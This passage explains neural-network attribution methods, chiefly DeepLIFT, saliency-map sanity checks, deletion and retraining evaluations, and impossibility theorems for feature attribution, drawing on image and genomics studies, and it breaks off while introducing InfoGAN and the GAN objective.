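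Since the chain rule needs only local multipliers, the components don't all have to be neural networks. Chen and colleagues extend the Rescale rule to chains that mix neural networks, decision trees and linear models. For example, a bank's loan model might use a credit score produced by another company's model. For each reference customer, the bank divides the credit score's contribution by the difference between the applicant's score and the reference customer's. It sends this multiplier to the other company, which uses it to split the contribution among the applicant's payment records and other data, so neither company has to show the other its model.

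## What has DeepLIFT found in trained networks, and where does it go wrong?

DeepLIFT can assign contributions to the wrong inputs even when they add up to the right total. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore tested it on two trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for simulated DNA. A different combination of its rules worked best on each network.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

The digit network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly. The researchers used several attribution methods to choose which pixels to erase so that the network would mistake one digit for another. Erasing the left side of an 8, for example, leaves something like a 3.

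For each pixel, they subtracted its contribution to the target class ("3") from its contribution to the original class ("8"). A pixel that contributes 2 to the "8" score and −1 to the "3" score has a difference of 3, so erasing it should help the 3 a lot. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 per image (20% of it), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target. In a softmax classifier, the log-odds between two classes is just the difference between their scores:

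$$\log\frac{P_3}{P_8} = s_3 - s_8$$

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel at every layer changed the log-odds the most across 1,000 test images, and switching some layers to the Rescale rule made the result worse. Integrated gradients did about as well with five steps as with ten, so a more accurate integral probably wouldn't have improved its results. Guided backpropagation was poor at telling the classes apart, perhaps because it discards negative signals.

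RevealCancel's advantage makes sense if some strokes of the 8 suppress neurons that would otherwise support a 3. Such a neuron may be inactive for both the 8 and the black reference image, in which case Rescale gives every pixel a contribution of zero through the neuron, including the pixels that suppress it. RevealCancel accounts for how the neuron would respond without those suppressing pixels, so it can identify them for erasure.

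The test favours methods with a black reference, because erasing a pixel turns it black. But RevealCancel still did better than integrated gradients, which used the same reference.

### Two motifs in simulated DNA

Certain proteins regulate genes by binding to DNA at short patterns of letters called motifs. The protein GATA1 binds to motifs such as GATAA and GATTA. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random 200-letter sequences and inserted motifs for GATA1 and another protein, TAL1, with up to three copies of each. A quarter of the sequences contained both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1 motifs, a quarter only TAL1 motifs, and a quarter neither. They then trained a network on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contained GATA1 motifs, whether it contained TAL1 motifs, and whether it contained both.

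For each test sequence, the researchers found the five stretches most similar to each motif and added up the contributions of their letters. A good method should give TAL1 high scores in the TAL1 task and low scores in the GATA1 task, with higher scores for closer matches. In the task that requires both motifs, it should give both high scores, and score them higher when they occur together.

Guided backpropagation (multiplied by the input) gave TAL1 positive scores in the GATA1 task. In the task that requires both motifs, it did not score TAL1 higher when GATA1 was also present. Scores from both this method and gradient times input jumped once a match reached a certain strength, then hardly rose for closer matches. This is the threshold problem from network B, and weak matches could score too high as a result, such as CAGTTG, a chance sequence one letter away from TAL1's CAGATG.

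In the task that requires both motifs, integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT with Rescale alone sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less. Detecting two motifs together is much like the computation in network C, where these methods can attribute the whole output to one input. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where the network combines the motifs, corrected the TAL1 scores.

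In the convolutional layers, however, RevealCancel added noise, so Shrikumar and colleagues preferred Rescale there. The noise probably came from assigning importance to accidental matches too weak to activate a motif detector. In the digit network, by contrast, positive and negative inputs that cancelled out inside inactive neurons seem to have carried useful information.

DeepLIFT also divided the credit among the copies of a motif in a sequence, so each copy's score depended on how many there were. A low score for one TAL1 motif may only mean that two others are nearby.

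Both experiments used data for which the right answer was fairly clear. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, which studies how cells cut and join RNA, argues that digits and simulated motifs don't necessarily represent real tasks. This is fair, but the simulation revealed failures that would have been hard to spot in real DNA, where nobody knows every motif that matters.

### From scores to binding motifs

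Genomics researchers had simpler ways to find motifs before they used DeepLIFT. The first layer of a typical DNA network consists of feature detectors that slide along the sequence, and researchers can convert each one into a pattern of letters. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method recovered many known motifs from the 300 detectors of Basset, an early network. But a network can spread one motif over several detectors and layers, as *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) also describes. Reading the detectors one at a time then produces fragments and near-duplicates of motifs.

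Another approach, in-silico mutagenesis, changes each letter to each of the other three and reruns the network after each change, so a sequence of 200 letters needs 600 reruns. This method can also miss a motif when either of two copies is enough for a high score, as with the inputs of network A. DeepLIFT is faster and can assign importance to both copies.

DeepLIFT scores individual letters in individual sequences, so researchers need a second program, TF-MoDISco, to find motifs. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a study of plant DNA, explains that the program picks out short segments whose contributions are well above the background level, groups similar segments, and combines each group into a motif. Researchers can then look up the motif in a database of known ones. *Multiple instance fine-mapping* used 400,000 such segments, half with positive and half with negative contributions, to find the motifs behind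 a network's predictions about genetic variants.

*ChromBPNet* applied TF-MoDISco to contribution scores from networks that predict how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins. It found 47 motifs in the human cell line K562, including a GATA1-TAL1 motif, which contains the pair that Shrikumar and colleagues had put into their simulation.

A motif found this way is a hypothesis about biology until an experiment supports it. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compared DeepLIFT scores with scores from a reporter assay, a laboratory test of how strongly pieces of DNA activate a gene. Of the 51,730 motif matches that at least one method identified as significant, both methods identified 20.4%, about four times the overlap expected by chance. Across all of the roughly 328,000 matches, the correlation between the two sets of scores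 was 0.43. But the network was trained on data from the same assay, so the comparison mostly checks whether two analyses of one dataset agree.

Editing the DNA of living cells is a stronger test. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues did this in 2021 to test BPNet, a network that predicts where four proteins bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to find the motifs. The network's predictions then suggested that one protein's motif often helps a second protein to bind, but not the other way round. When the researchers changed single letters in the cells' DNA with CRISPR, the changes in binding confirmed this pattern. The experiment tested the network's predictions more directly than it tested DeepLIFT.

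Even a reliable score describes only what a network needed for its task. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* used one network to predict protein binding in mouse embryonic stem cells and another to predict chromatin accessibility. The binding network recovered the expected motifs for all five proteins, but the accessibility network didn't recover Nanog's. Someone with only the accessibility network could easily have concluded that the Nanog motif did nothing.

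### How the reference changes the answer

Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical and suggest asking what you want to measure differences against. The documentation for their software, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *deeplift* page, gives the more practical advice to use a reference that keeps the properties you don't care about and scrambles the ones you do.

DeepLIFT has been tried on DNA with two kinds of reference. One fills every position with the background frequencies of the four letters (0.3 each for A and T, 0.2 each for C and G). The other shuffles the original sequence, which keeps its letters but usually destroys its motifs.

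Suppose a network adds 0.1 to its score for every G or C and 5 for a GATA1 motif. A sequence of 200 letters has 120 Gs and Cs and one motif, so it scores 12 + 5 = 17. The background reference contains the equivalent of 80 Gs and Cs and no motif, so it scores 8. DeepLIFT attributes 5 of the 9-point difference to the motif and 4 to the extra Gs and Cs. If the reference is instead a shuffled copy of the sequence, it still has 120 Gs and Cs but loses the motif, so it scores 12, and DeepLIFT attributes the whole 5-point difference to the motif.

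Both answers are correct, but the shuffled reference hides the network's reliance on letter composition. This makes the shuffled reference useful for finding motifs, but a bad choice for checking whether the network responds to the number of Gs and Cs instead of to motifs.

The choice of reference also affects DeepLIFT's results on images. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs described in the documentation, the outlines of objects stood out when the reference was a blurred copy of the photograph. A black reference image gave more confusing maps, possibly because they also reflected the network's use of colour.

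Wang and colleagues say there is still no agreed guideline for choosing a reference. One sensible precaution is to run the network on the reference alone and check that it gives the output expected for a neutral input. Another is to average attributions over several references, as genomics researchers often do with shuffled sequences.

### One function, two sets of attributions

DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so it can give different attributions to two networks whose outputs are always the same. Consider

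$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, both formulas reduce to the same expression. If it is less than 1, both give 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function.

When the input changes from the reference (0, 0) to $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, the outputs of $f$ and $g$ both rise from 0 to 1. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, and its output rises by 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5. The contributions are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 for $x_2$. In $g$, the first ReLU turns the rise of 3 in $x_1$ into a rise of 2, and the outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, so the contributions are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

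RevealCancel also gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, but this agreement is a coincidence. For $\max(0, a + b - 4)$ at $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, it gives 0.6 to $a$ and 0.4 to $b$. If $b$ instead enters through two separate ReLU neurons, with weights of 2 and −1, the function is the same for all non-negative inputs. But RevealCancel now gives about 0.86 and 0.14, because the two contributions from $b$ partly cancel.

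Someone affected by a model's decision has good reason to want invariance. If two loan models would always treat an applicant identically, it is strange for one explanation to put twice as much weight on her debts as the other does. Also, nobody usually chooses between $f$ and $g$, since training could produce either.

One reply is that researchers may want attributions to reflect the internal computation, and those studying hidden neurons have good reason to. In $g$, the threshold of 1 applies only to $x_1$, so the contribution of $x_1$ falls from 3 to 2. In $f$, the threshold applies after the network has subtracted one input from the other, and Rescale spreads the threshold's effect over both inputs. The attributions differ because the networks apply the threshold and the subtraction in different orders.

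This reply works better for contributions from hidden neurons, which differ between the two networks, than for a heatmap of the inputs. Someone comparing heatmaps from two separately trained networks can't tell whether a difference comes from the functions the networks compute or only from how they compute them.

### Pooling, gates and attention

DeepLIFT's 2017 rules cover weighted sums (including convolutions) and functions of a single input. Many networks contain other operations, and each needs a rule for dividing credit among its inputs.

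Max-pooling passes on the largest of several activations. The gradient gives all the credit to the neuron with the largest activation for the actual input, which can break summation-to-delta if a different neuron was largest for the reference. Suppose two neurons have activations of 5 and 1 for the reference and 2 and 4 for the actual input. The output falls from 5 to 4, but the gradient method gives the second neuron a contribution of 3, the rise in its activation. This problem doesn't occur if both neurons have the same reference activation. According to Ecosyste.ms, the DeepSHAP software keeps the total correct by assigning the change to whichever neuron was largest in one of the two runs. Lundberg and Lee's fairer way of dividing a maximum takes too much computation for large networks.

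**Multiplicative gates** multiply one signal by another to control how much of it passes. If the two signals rise from 1 and 1 to 3 and 2, their product rises by 5. But multiplying each signal's change by its gradient at the new values gives a total of 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. DeepExplain, another software package, uses the gradient and so can break summation-to-delta. DeepSHAP divides the change in the product between the two signals, which keeps the total correct. A third approach treats the gate as a fixed weight and assigns the whole change to the other signal. An input that acts only by opening the gate then gets no credit, even if the output depends on it.

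**Attention**, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions, is harder for DeepLIFT to handle. The network calculates a score for each position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and multiplies the weights by other activations. The softmax has many inputs, so the Rescale rule for single-input functions doesn't apply, and the multiplication raises the same problem as gates do. Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, say that DeepSHAP doesn't naturally extend to attention. They instead use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers and, as a simple convention, divide the credit for a gated product equally between its two factors.

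The available software also limits which rule people can use. The package by DeepLIFT's inventors includes RevealCancel, but it supports a narrow range of networks, and its code had not changed for about four years when Ecosyste.ms catalogued it. Its documentation recommends DeepSHAP, DeepExplain or Captum for other networks. None of these includes RevealCancel, which is difficult to add to software that replaces the gradient of each operation. Many people who use "DeepLIFT" are therefore using Rescale, which performed worse than RevealCancel on the digits.

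### Recent tests in genomics

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, compared DeepLIFT with plain gradients on a much larger problem. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people, and used Captum to calculate the attributions.

Reynolds and Pan added 400 artificial variants with known relationships to height, which gave them a partial answer key. A hundred were additive, so each copy had a similar effect. A hundred were dominant, so one copy had about the same effect as two. A hundred were recessive, so they had an effect only when two copies were present. The other hundred formed 50 pairs whose members affected height only in combination. Reynolds and Pan then counted how many artificial variants each method ranked in its top 1%.

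A separate test gave a network one decoy, made by shuffling genotypes between people, for every real variant. The number of decoys near the top of a ranking estimates how many real variants are there by chance.

| | Plain gradient | DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive variants found | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dominant variants found | 99% | 39% | 99% |
| Recessive variants found | 15% | 1% | 24% |
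| Interacting variants found | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Estimated precision | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Composite score | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The precision figures imply that about 2,200 of DeepLIFT's top 11,703 variants were decoys, compared with about 900 for plain gradients. The composite score combines the share of artificial variants found, the precision, and how consistent the attributions were across ten separately trained networks. Plain gradients scored highest, and integrated gradients performed almost identically to DeepLIFT.

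The choice of reference may explain much of DeepLIFT's poor result. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype at each position as the reference, then ranked the variants by the average size of their attributions over everyone in the test set. Anyone with the most common genotype at a position gets an attribution of zero there. Suppose two variants each add half a centimetre to predicted height, and 40% of people carry the first and 12% carry the second. The gradient is 0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's average attributions are 0.2 and 0.06, so the rarer variant ranks lower despite having the same effect on its carriers.

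The effect of SmoothGrad fits this explanation. Adding noise moves every genotype away from the reference, so people who don't carry the variant also contribute to its score. DeepLIFT improved greatly with SmoothGrad, while the plain gradient, which has no reference, barely changed. Rarity can't be the full explanation, though, because many of the additive variants were also fairly rare and every method found all of them.

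*Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* used the average genotype as its DeepLIFT reference instead of the most common one. With that reference, people without the rarer variant in the example above would get a small negative attribution instead of zero.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, argue that genomics relies on anecdotes to judge interpretability methods. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers and checked 100 of the results by hand, with 98% agreement. Of the papers, 86% used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results to judge whether they seemed right, and only 2.81% included laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successes. The survey covers many methods besides DeepLIFT, but these habits would make it hard to notice when any of them failed.

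They also tested DeepLIFT and four other methods on three large DNA networks, using the known binding sites of five proteins. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best on the 20 most important positions, with an overlap score of 0.494 (shared positions divided by positions in either list), or about 13 shared positions out of 20. The two methods agreed much less here than in the height networks, where they were nearly interchangeable.

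To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues masked letters in order of attributed importance and measured how fast the prediction fell. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif, DeepLIFT's ranking produced one of the two slowest falls in the network they show. In-silico mutagenesis produced the fastest, but it has an advantage in this test because it also works by changing letters and measuring the output.

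On the same network, all five methods located CTCF's binding sites reasonably well, with a median overlap above 0.5. For GATA1, four methods had medians between about 0.2 and 0.4, and the fifth did worse. For SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions with unusual letter composition, the overlap was close to zero in most sequences. Zhou and colleagues suspect that composition confounds the explanations. If the networks rely on composition, the attributions could be right about the networks and still miss the binding sites. But masking the letters that the methods rated as important for SP1 and TBP barely lowered the predictions, so the methods hadn't found a small set of letters that the networks depended on.

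*Beyond Motif Localization* (2026) built synthetic DNA datasets with known rules about the order, spacing and logical combination of motifs. It tested whether the scores from five attribution methods were consistent with those rules, including the signs of the contributions. The methods often located the motifs well but did poorly at capturing the logic of rules that required several motifs together or depended on context.

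DeepLIFT would struggle with this because it can give the same attributions whether a network requires both motifs or only one. Suppose network A outputs 1 if either motif is present, and network C outputs 1 only if both are. For a sequence with both motifs, RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to each motif in both networks, and so do exact Shapley values. To tell the networks apart, a researcher would have to delete one motif and see whether the output stayed at 1 or fell to 0.

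## Do attribution maps depend on what the network has learned?

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It can outline a dog in a photograph without any training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output was strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A map that highlights the dog is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned. As a more direct check, they proposed destroying what the network has learned and seeing whether the map changes.

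### Random weights and shuffled labels

Their first test starts with a trained network and replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers. It recomputes the map, randomises the next layer down, and continues until no learned weights remain. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 3 may carry the label 8. A new network of the same design then trains until it fits more than 95% of these labels, which it can only do by memorising them. On new images it does no better than guessing. The new network's maps are then compared with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same images. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same map for a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map couldn't be explaining how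 the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on a large ImageNet classifier and on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing:

| | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
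| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still highlights the digit |

The product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation also failed the first test.

Guided backpropagation probably failed less severely than this suggests. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were random. But in their own experiments, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer, which makes the final decision.

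### Why the outline survives

Whether gradient times input and integrated gradients pass the test depends on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. Two were rank correlations, which check whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. One used signed values and the other used absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns in two images, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high as the weights became random, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

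A simple calculation explains the gap. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are nonzero, as in a typical MNIST digit, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients. Both products are zero on the other four fifths of the pixels. If we rank the pixels by absolute value, the zeros tie for last place in both maps, and the rank correlation is about 0.98. If we keep the signs, the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings, and the correlation is about 0. So a correlation of 0.98 can come entirely from the black background, and almost any method that multiplies by the input would fail a test based on absolute values.

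The signed measure is a fairer test of the methods, but a person looking at a heatmap mostly sees the outline. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake an integrated gradients map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. They didn't test DeepLIFT, but they list it among the methods that approximate the product of input and gradient. DeepLIFT shares the problem because it assigns zero contribution to any pixel that matches the reference, whatever the weights are.

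Even the plain gradient can show edges in an untrained network with random weights, because the convolutional design is enough to produce them. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one 3 by 3 feature detector, a ReLU at each position, and a sum over all positions. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. In a uniform patch of the image, the same pattern of neurons is active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

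Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed gradient times input so that it passes the checks. They compute the product for every class and keep a pixel only if its product for the chosen class is positive and the highest of all classes, or negative and the lowest. In a random network with 1,000 classes, this should keep only one or two pixels in every thousand, so the map goes almost blank. In a trained network, the predicted class has a much higher score than the others, so the method keeps more of its pixels.

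A map can pass both tests without explaining anything. For example, a program that drew random static, using the network's weights to seed the random numbers, would pass. Failing is more informative, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights can't help anyone debug them.

### Tasks with a known answer

MNIST is an awkward dataset for these tests because each image contains only a digit. If a trained network and a random one both respond mainly to the digit, the correct maps for the two are similar, so the similarity isn't a fault of the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspect that ImageNet has a similar problem, since its photographs tend to show one centred object.

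They built tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant by design, so the correct map is known in advance. In one, a digit appears alone, with a rectangle or with an empty circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape was added, and both were 99% accurate. In another task, each image combines two small photographs. One, from five classes such as espresso and banana, determines the label. The other, from five classes such as baboon and payphone, is irrelevant. The network was about 77% accurate.

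In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. The maps looked clearly different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test. They conclude that its earlier failure may have come from the choice of task, and that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients. This evidence is rather weak, because they judged the maps by eye.

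Tests with planted answers depend on the network having learned the intended rule, which is safer to assume at 99% accuracy than at 77%. Results from toy tasks may also not carry over. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried generating images from rules to get correct maps, but this limited them to very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to more complex ones.

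### Why some backward rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by asking a narrower question. They took one trained network and compared its maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class. For guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the methods that did respond to the class, including DeepLIFT, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

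Their explanation starts with what happens at each layer. Many of these rules multiply the signal by a matrix (a table of numbers) that has no negative entries. Take a layer with two neurons and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose the signal for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the signal for "dog" as (0, 1):

| Layers passed | "Cat" signal | "Dog" signal |
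|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

Each layer mixes the signals with only positive weights, so the signals become more alike. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same pattern. Choosing a different class can then change only the pattern's overall strength or sign, and rescaling the map for display removes differences in strength.

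The theorem applies to infinitely many layers, but convergence can be very fast. Sixt and colleagues sent random signals back from the top of a six-layer network using one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. By the end, the signals typically had a cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If the top right entry above is −0.4 instead of 0.4, the two signals stay at right angles however many layers they pass through. The ordinary gradient uses matrices with both positive and negative entries, and it didn't converge in the experiments.

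DeepLIFT is more complicated because it tracks positive and negative contributions separately. But a negative weight flips a contribution's sign at the next layer, so the two streams keep mixing. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as they had predicted from their theory. This is good evidence for their explanation because they changed only the part of the method that should matter under the theory.

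The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which isn't a plain chain of matrix multiplications because it discards negative signals. Nie and colleagues address that case by proving that guided backpropagation largely recovers the input.

These results are compatible with Yona and Greenfeld's. A network trained to recognise added shapes can learn early layers that respond to shapes and ignore digits. Guided backpropagation could reflect those early layers correctly and still be almost insensitive to the last layer. This would also explain why the problem went unnoticed for so long, since the standard datasets rarely put two competing objects in one image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a more favourable view of these maps, arguing that they represent the input information used in a decision rather than a score for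 each input. It also notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations.

### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

A deletion test checks whether the pixels with the highest attributions actually matter to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues' experiment with turning an 8 into a 3 was a test of this kind. A common version deletes pixels one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how far the predicted class's probability $f$ has fallen after each deletion. For one image and $L$ deletions, the score is

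$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.475. If another ranking of the same pixels gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.3, so the first ranking is better.

Deleting a pixel means replacing it with another colour. Tomsett and colleagues compared using the dataset's average colour with using random colours, on a CIFAR-10 classifier and maps from four methods, including DeepSHAP. They found that details like this can substantially change the maps' scores. The scores were also unreliable for individual images, and different deletion-based measures didn't seem to capture the same property.

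The more basic problem is that the probability may fall only because the network handles damaged images badly. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to use axioms instead.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). It deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image in the dataset, then trains a new network on the damaged images. If the deleted pixels were important, the new network should be much less accurate. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random deletion in this test.

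But retraining produces a different network, which can use evidence that the first one did not use. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by the left ear, so a perfect map marks the left ear. If the left ear is deleted from the images and the network is retrained, it can learn to use the right ear instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and the perfect map gets a bad score.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of distortion in the signs of the attributions. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest positive attributions first, so those with negative attributions remain, and many of these can lie on the object. Suppose some pixels on a kite raise the "kite" score by 1 and every other class's score by 2. They lower the probability of "kite", so an explanation of that probability gives them negative attributions.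 But they still show part of a kite, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the kite from them.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the effect with integrated gradients, removing 90% of the features. When they ranked features by absolute size instead, the retrained network's accuracy was 6% below the result for random deletion, so integrated gradients did identify relevant features. They also reversed the test, keeping the highest-ranked features and deleting the rest. The resulting images looked similar to those from ROAR, but accuracy after retraining was over 20% higher.

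They recommend the reversed test and suggest retraining only the final layer on a small part of the data, which was about 100 times faster. This also leaves the rest of the original network unchanged, so the result is more closely tied to the network under study. However, a test that keeps the marked parts of an image can reward an incomplete map. If a classifier uses both of a dog's ears but could recognise the dog from either one, a map that marks only one ear could still do well.

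Deng and colleagues report that researchers do not accept any current strategy for evaluating attribution methods as objective, and that different strategies often lead to very different conclusions. A claim that one method is better than another therefore means little unless it specifies the strategy used to compare them.

### When attributions can't answer the question

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large group of methods, this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem has these premises:

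1. The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output (or the average output over several references).
2. The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
3. At least some of the references lie outside the range of feature values that the user is asking about.
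4. The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
5. The user sees only the attributions and wants a rule that works for every possible model.

Under these premises, no rule for telling two kinds of local behaviour apart beats random guessing in the worst case. The share of models of the first kind that a rule is guaranteed to identify correctly, plus the same share for the second kind, is at most 1, and a coin flip already achieves that total.

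Two small networks with one input show how the proof works:

$$F(x) = \max(0, x)$$

$$G(x) = 1.5\max(0, x) - 2.5\max(0, x - 0.8)$$

Both networks, $F$ and $G$, output 0 at the reference $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so a complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 1 in each. If $x is a loan applicant's income and the output is her score, then near $x = 1$ a higher income raises her score under $F$ and lowers it under $G$. The same attribution is therefore compatible with opposite advice. The general proof fixes whatever behaviour the user cares about near the input, then changes the function further away until the attribution has the desired value. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the model can use one such function for each.

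DeepLIFT meets the first premise, completeness, through summation-to-delta, but it doesn't always meet the second, linearity. The networks $f$ and $g$ in the previous section compute the same function but get different Rescale attributions. Subtracting $g$ from $f$ gives a network whose output is always zero. A complete and linear method would have to give both inputs zero, but Rescale gives them −0.5 and 0.5 (the attributions for $f$ minus those for $g$). The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover DeepLIFT.

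The conclusion still applies to DeepLIFT, however, because the proof only needs networks in which each feature has a separate set of neurons, and DeepLIFT satisfies the second premise for those networks. Both of its rules give an attribution of 1 for $F$ and $G$. Anyone using DeepLIFT to predict the effect of a small change can therefore be misled in the same way.

The plain gradient is 1 for $F$ and −1 for $G$, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes, though it can fail for larger ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* blames such failures in general on people using a method for a question it wasn't designed to answer. Here the user wants a sensitivity, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give attributions.

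The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might rarely bend like $G$. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output more. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all tests. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

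*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that a feature ranking can't be both faithful and stable when features largely duplicate each other. Two equally accurate models can then rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the other.

### Finding a feature the network shouldn't use

Suppose an X-ray classifier predicts disease partly from a watermark that one hospital adds to its images. Finding such spurious features is one of the most common reasons for making a saliency map. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested a simple form of this task. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the size of its attribution predicted an unusually large change in the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were again mostly close to guessing, as were the gradient methods on images.

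The test was automated, and for images it treated each pixel separately. A person searching for a watermark would look at a whole region and might notice it even if the individual pixel values were unreliable. But people may also see what they expect, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias when a map highlights edges on an object that seems relevant to the class.

If someone already suspects the watermark, they can change it and rerun the network. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes that the network's output can't change faster than its input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so searching a whole image this way isn't practical without some idea of where to look.

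## How does InfoGAN make a latent code carry meaning?

InfoGAN acts during training, unlike gradient visualisation and DeepLIFT. It rewards an image generator when a second network can predict some of the generator's inputs from the image alone. An ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN) has no such reward, and its inputs usually have no separate meanings.

### What an ordinary GAN rewards

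Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data. Both networks train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

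$$\min_G \max_D V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

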